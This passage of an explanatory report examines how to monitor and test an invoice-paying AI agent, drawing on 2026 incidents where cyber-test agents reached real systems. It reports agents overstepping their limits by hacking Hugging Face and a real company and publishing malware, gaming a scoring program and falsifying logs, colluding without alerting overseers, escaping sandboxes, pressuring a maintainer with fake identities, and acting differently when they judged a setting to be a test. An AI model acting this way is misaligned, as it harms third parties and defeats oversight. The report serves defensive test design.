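Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a payments company runs the invoice agent for about 30 firms the size of the furniture maker. The agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, and 5 of them are harmful. The monitor misses 10% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

true alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

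Only about 4% of the alarms are real. A clerk who spent two minutes on each alarm would need three and a half hours a day to review them all. The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates.

| Missed | Wrongly flagged | Harmful calls caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| 17% | 0.4% | 4.2 | 40 | 9.4% |
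| 70.3% | 31.9% | 1.5 | 3,188 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.045% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |

The second row uses Anthropic's figures for auto mode, and the third uses those from Ji and colleagues. Compared with the first row, halving the miss rate would catch one more harmful call every four days, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare the clerk 50 alarms a day.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the error rates. If the monitor blocks every flagged call, it stops 4.5 of the 5 harmful ones and holds up 100 legitimate ones. If it instead sends flagged calls to a clerk who rejects harmful ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the clerk stops only about 0.6 of the 5. A clerk who expects some alarms to be real would probably do better, but a good monitor can still lose much of its value when a tired person makes the final decision.

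The company can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer calls. If a quarter of the calls are payments, and all five harmful calls are among them, a monitor that checks only payments raises 25 false alarms instead of 100.

### Fewer approvals, or one for every consequential action

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for fewer approvals because human attention is limited, and each routine request leaves less of it for dangerous ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two developers, Perplexity and Anthropic, also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

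*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) favours lighter checks for low-risk steps but recommends that high-impact actions generally wait for a preview, confirmation or explicit approval. The best argument for this is that a system that chooses which payments to show an approver will sometimes leave out a harmful one, and the approver then has no chance to reject it.

The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that a selective system sends to the approver, *d*₁ the share of those that she catches when requests are few, and *d*₂ the share she catches when she has to approve every consequential action. Fewer approvals stop more harm if

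*s* × *d*₁ > *d*₂

If *d*₁ is 17% and *d*₂ is 5%, as for testers early and late in a session, the selective system needs to pick out only about 30% of the harmful actions to do better. But in Yan's study, the model picked out all seven harmful actions, and people still blocked no more of them than people who decided on every action. This may be because eighteen actions were too few to tire anyone.

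How much approvals slow an agent also depends on its job. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, so an agent with that mix could wait for approval of each irreversible action without much delay. For the invoice agent, two of the four calls in a normal run, the payment and the email, are irreversible. People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

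Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures cannot establish which mode is safer, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

A randomised trial could show how well human approvers and automatic monitors catch harmful payments. Researchers would assign clerks at many companies to approve every payment, to approve only those that a monitor selects, or to leave all blocking to the monitor. Once a week for ten weeks, the researchers would plant a harmful payment to a dummy bank among the clerks' normal work. Each planted payment should comply with the payment policy but still be harmful, such as one that ignores an agreed discount, because software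 already blocks payments that break the policy. The researchers would count every planted payment that went through, including those no clerk saw, and record the clerks' time and the delays to legitimate payments.

An auditor needs about 80 planted payments per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 20% and 40%, if the results are independent. They would not be independent, because a clerk who misses one planted payment is likely to miss the next. Each group therefore needs about 150 planted payments, or 15 clerks with ten each, using the same correction as for similar red-team attacks and again setting ρ to 0.1.

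One planted payment a week is probably more than most clerks would normally see, and it might keep them unusually alert. The researchers could check this by giving some clerks only one in the ten weeks. If selective approval let the fewest planted payments through, the furniture maker should send Ana fewer requests. If the monitor alone did just as well, her approvals would only add delay.

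## Does a passed test show how the agent will behave in deployment?

In the furniture maker's tests, all the harmful payments go to a dummy bank. The company needs to know whether an agent that behaves well in these tests will behave as well with a real bank. The best reason to expect this is that a language model's output depends only on its context and on chance. If a test gives the same model, in the same harness, the same text as a real run, the model can't distinguish the two and will misbehave equally often in both.

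In practice, test conditions differ from deployment in many ways. A test mailbox may hold 300 tidy invoices, while the real one holds years of forwarded threads, duplicate scans and unresolved disputes. Testers may switch off safeguards that the live agent has, or use simulated tools with access to fewer systems. The company may change the model or add a tool after the test. The test may also contain signs that it is artificial, which may change how the model acts.

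### Three tests that reached the outside world

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted on real outside systems. In such tests, an agent has to break into a practice target, often to retrieve hidden data. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped different failures together.

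| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents defeated it | Left open by mistake | None, because testers granted access on purpose |
| What the agents had been told | To use only one specified software flaw | That they were in a simulation with no internet access | To solve the challenge, with no rule against involving outsiders |
| What was switched off | Filters against cyber misuse, product instructions, automatic review | Filters and monitoring used in products | Developers' filters against cyber misuse |
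| Outside activity | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Four cases, the earliest in January | 25–28 July |
| Discovery | 20 July | 24 July for three cases, August for the fourth | 28 July |

Martin sees one failure common to all of them: "You just don't test without monitoring."

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

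On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that agents also had administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

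On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They connected the runs to the attack on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their work.

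Many of these agents had tasks with no permitted solution. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often noted in their reasoning that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but none alerted OpenAI.

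The independent review has limits. Agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the reviewers found only small, obvious trials of this. The three reviewers could not read all the text, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, so the review does not assess the decision of 27 June.

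OpenAI has since added independent layers of network isolation and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and they are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

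OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day, it had found that agents had gained access to three organisations' systems in incidents going back to April. It notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

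An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open. The instructions also failed to specify which systems the agents could attack. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real.
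- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents more to the set-up than to the models. In a follow-up assessment, it revised this view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other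 case as serious.

Anthropic has since introduced monitors that can block actions during a test, strengthened its test environments, and set requirements for outside firms that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable attacker could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

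General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the test itself. In some runs, a faulty prompt had wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and 21% is not a dependable failure rate. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also plans an independent review by METR.

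### Models that act differently in a test

Evaluation awareness is the usual term for a model detecting that it is in a test. The familiar worry is that such a model will behave better than it would in real use, as a driver does near a speed camera. Anthropic's latest measurements point the other way. It rebuilt parts of the summer's incidents as simulations and counted how often its models misbehaved:

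| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking exercise had no permitted solution, and the program running it tried to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning described at least part of the setting as fake. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

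A short calculation shows why this makes test results hard to transfer. Let *f* be the share of runs that the agent treats as fake, *h*₁ its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and *h*₂ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

*f* × *h*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *h*₂

Suppose the invoice agent treats half its test runs as fake, misbehaves in 60% of those and never misbehaves otherwise. The test will show a misbehaviour rate of 30%. If the agent mistakes one real run in 1,000 for a test, the rate in use will be 0.06%, or 12 of the furniture maker's 20,000 invoices a year. If an agent instead behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, the test can understate the rate. If it suspects 90% of test runs and misbehaves in 1% of the rest, the test will show 0.1%, but the rate in use could be 1%, or 200 invoices a year.

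An auditor cannot infer *f* from the model's reasoning alone, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its actions. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the company was real. In replays of its run, it acted against the real company 69% of the time. The rate was 67% with an added record showing that the company had existed for years. It fell to 23% with a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator.

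Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how serious the problem was. None of them had set a task with no permitted solution in an environment that showed mixed signs of being simulated. Anthropic has now added such a test and thinks other gaps probably remain.

### What the incidents imply for ordinary agents

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the phrase "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. On this view, the tests were too permissive to show much about how products behave. OpenAI's preliminary experiments support this view. When agents took ExploitGym with the instructions and harness of its Codex product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models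 would have blocked all three incidents it first reported.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, draws a different lesson from the same events. He points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorised routes, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Anthropic's sandbox results support his view, because the agents tried to get out of the sandbox during ordinary software and data tasks. Product safeguards also have gaps. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

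Both readings can be right about different things. The summer's incidents are not a sound basis for estimating how often an invoice agent will misbehave, because the furniture maker will never tell its agent to attack anything. But they are good evidence about what happens when a limit exists only in the instructions, or when the people in charge are wrong about what the agent can reach. They also show what some agents do when a task has no permitted solution, a situation the invoice agent will face whenever the bank rejects a valid payment. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work when it ran into a similar obstacle.

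*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into both companies and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

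### What a safe and informative test needs

The furniture maker's agent is far less able to break into computers when it has only four tools, but in a careless test it could still pay a real supplier twice or email a false accusation of fraud. Five precautions follow from the summer's failures.

Before the agent starts, a script inside the test copy should check that the copy is isolated by trying to reach the real bank, the real mail server, the open internet and every service that the copy shares with other systems. All these attempts should fail. If a supplier runs the test, someone at the furniture maker should see the results of this check, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that their connection was open. OpenAI found that one barrier is not enough for a capable agent.

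The agent's written instructions should list the systems it may use, here the dummy bank, the test mail server and the copied order database, and tell it to stop and report if it cannot finish within those limits. Opus 4.7's response to an explicit prohibition suggests that this helps. But OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways around a clear rule about which flaw to use, so the network and the tools have to enforce the same list. Testers should know which tasks have no permitted solution and count an honest report of failure on those tasks as a pass.

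Each run should have its own credentials, valid only in the test copy, so that testers can trace and stop it separately. OpenAI's agents had shared a credential for an internal service, and OpenAI removed that credential from new research runs after the July outage.

A person or program has to watch the test as it runs, and should judge the agent's actions both with and without its reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't read them. With the research model, the same monitor detected the harm only because the model's reasoning mentioned it. The agent must also have no access to the logs, since OpenAI's agents tampered with some of theirs.

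The person on duty should be able to halt every run without asking a manager, and should do so if nobody can explain an alert within a fixed time. This rule might have changed the outcome on 27 June. The agent also needs a working way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 did not have. Testers should try both the halt control and the agent's way to give up before the first run.

These precautions make a test safer, but some of them also make it look more artificial. The company can measure how this affects the agent by running the same cases in two versions, one with believable supplier names, a long email history and replies in the real bank's format, and one with obvious signs of a test, such as a supplier called "Example Ltd". If the agent misbehaves in 2% of one set and 15% of the other, its behaviour depends on how realistic the test looks, and the company should not rely on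 either rate as a forecast.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the version of the agent the company tested. OpenAI warns in its report that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a security gap. The furniture maker does not need to repeat every test after every change, but it should decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

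| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full set, including the check on isolation |
| New tool or wider permission | The permission script, and attacks that combine the tool with existing ones |
| New instructions or saved-note format | Ambiguous tasks, obstacles and hijacking attempts |
| New source of outside text | Hijacking attempts through that source |
| New monitor or approval rule | Planted harmful payments, and a count of legitimate ones blocked |
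| New test supplier or test network | The check on isolation, before any agent runs |

A better model can make an unchanged test environment unsafe. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The furniture maker may also not notice if the model maker updates a hosted model, so it should request a fixed version where one is available and record the version used in every run.

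Some reasons to retest come from outside the company. Anthropic read about OpenAI's incidents, checked its own records, and found its own. The furniture maker should retest when another company reports that an agent with similar tools has failed, or when its own live results are worse than it expected from the tests. After a repair, it should also look for new failures, as OpenAI's return to testing on 7 July showed.

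### Releasing the agent in stages

A staged release tests the prediction on real work while limiting the damage if it is wrong. In the first stage, the invoice agent could process real invoices, which are messier than test data, while the harness sends its payments to the dummy bank and Ana pays the suppliers herself. This carries almost no risk. In the second stage, the agent could pay ten established suppliers up to €500 per invoice, with each day's payments held until 4 p.m. The company could then add suppliers or raise the limit, making one change at a time so it can identify the cause of any new errors.

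Before each stage, the company should write down what it expects and what result would make it stop. Suppose the tests suggest that the agent mishandles at most 0.5% of invoices, or about five in a stage of 1,000. If the true rate were 0.5%, ten or more errors would occur only about 3% of the time, so ten errors would be a good reason to halt the release and find out what the tests missed. If there were no errors, the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.3% for similar invoices.

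To count errors fairly, Ana has to check a random sample of payments, as well as those a monitor flags, against the bank's ledger and the original emails. If she checked only the flagged payments, she would miss any errors the monitor missed. If 20 of all the payments are wrong and she checks a random 5%, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error.

Ordinary invoices also show little about how the agent handles fraud, because a fraudster may not appear during a trial month. The company can send its own doctored invoices to the live mailbox and have the harness divert any payments for them to the dummy bank. This tests the agent with its real instructions, notes and safeguards, but the harness must identify the planted invoices without revealing to the model which ones they are.

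Evaluators already treat experience in use as evidence. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. At the time, nobody knew that an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's machine during a test in January. The break-in shows that a serious failure can go unnoticed for seven months, though it does not contradict METR's point about public use because it happened in a test. A month with no known incidents from the invoice agent is reassuring only if Ana's checks would have caught a bad payment. The company can test this by counting how many of the planted bad payments she catches.
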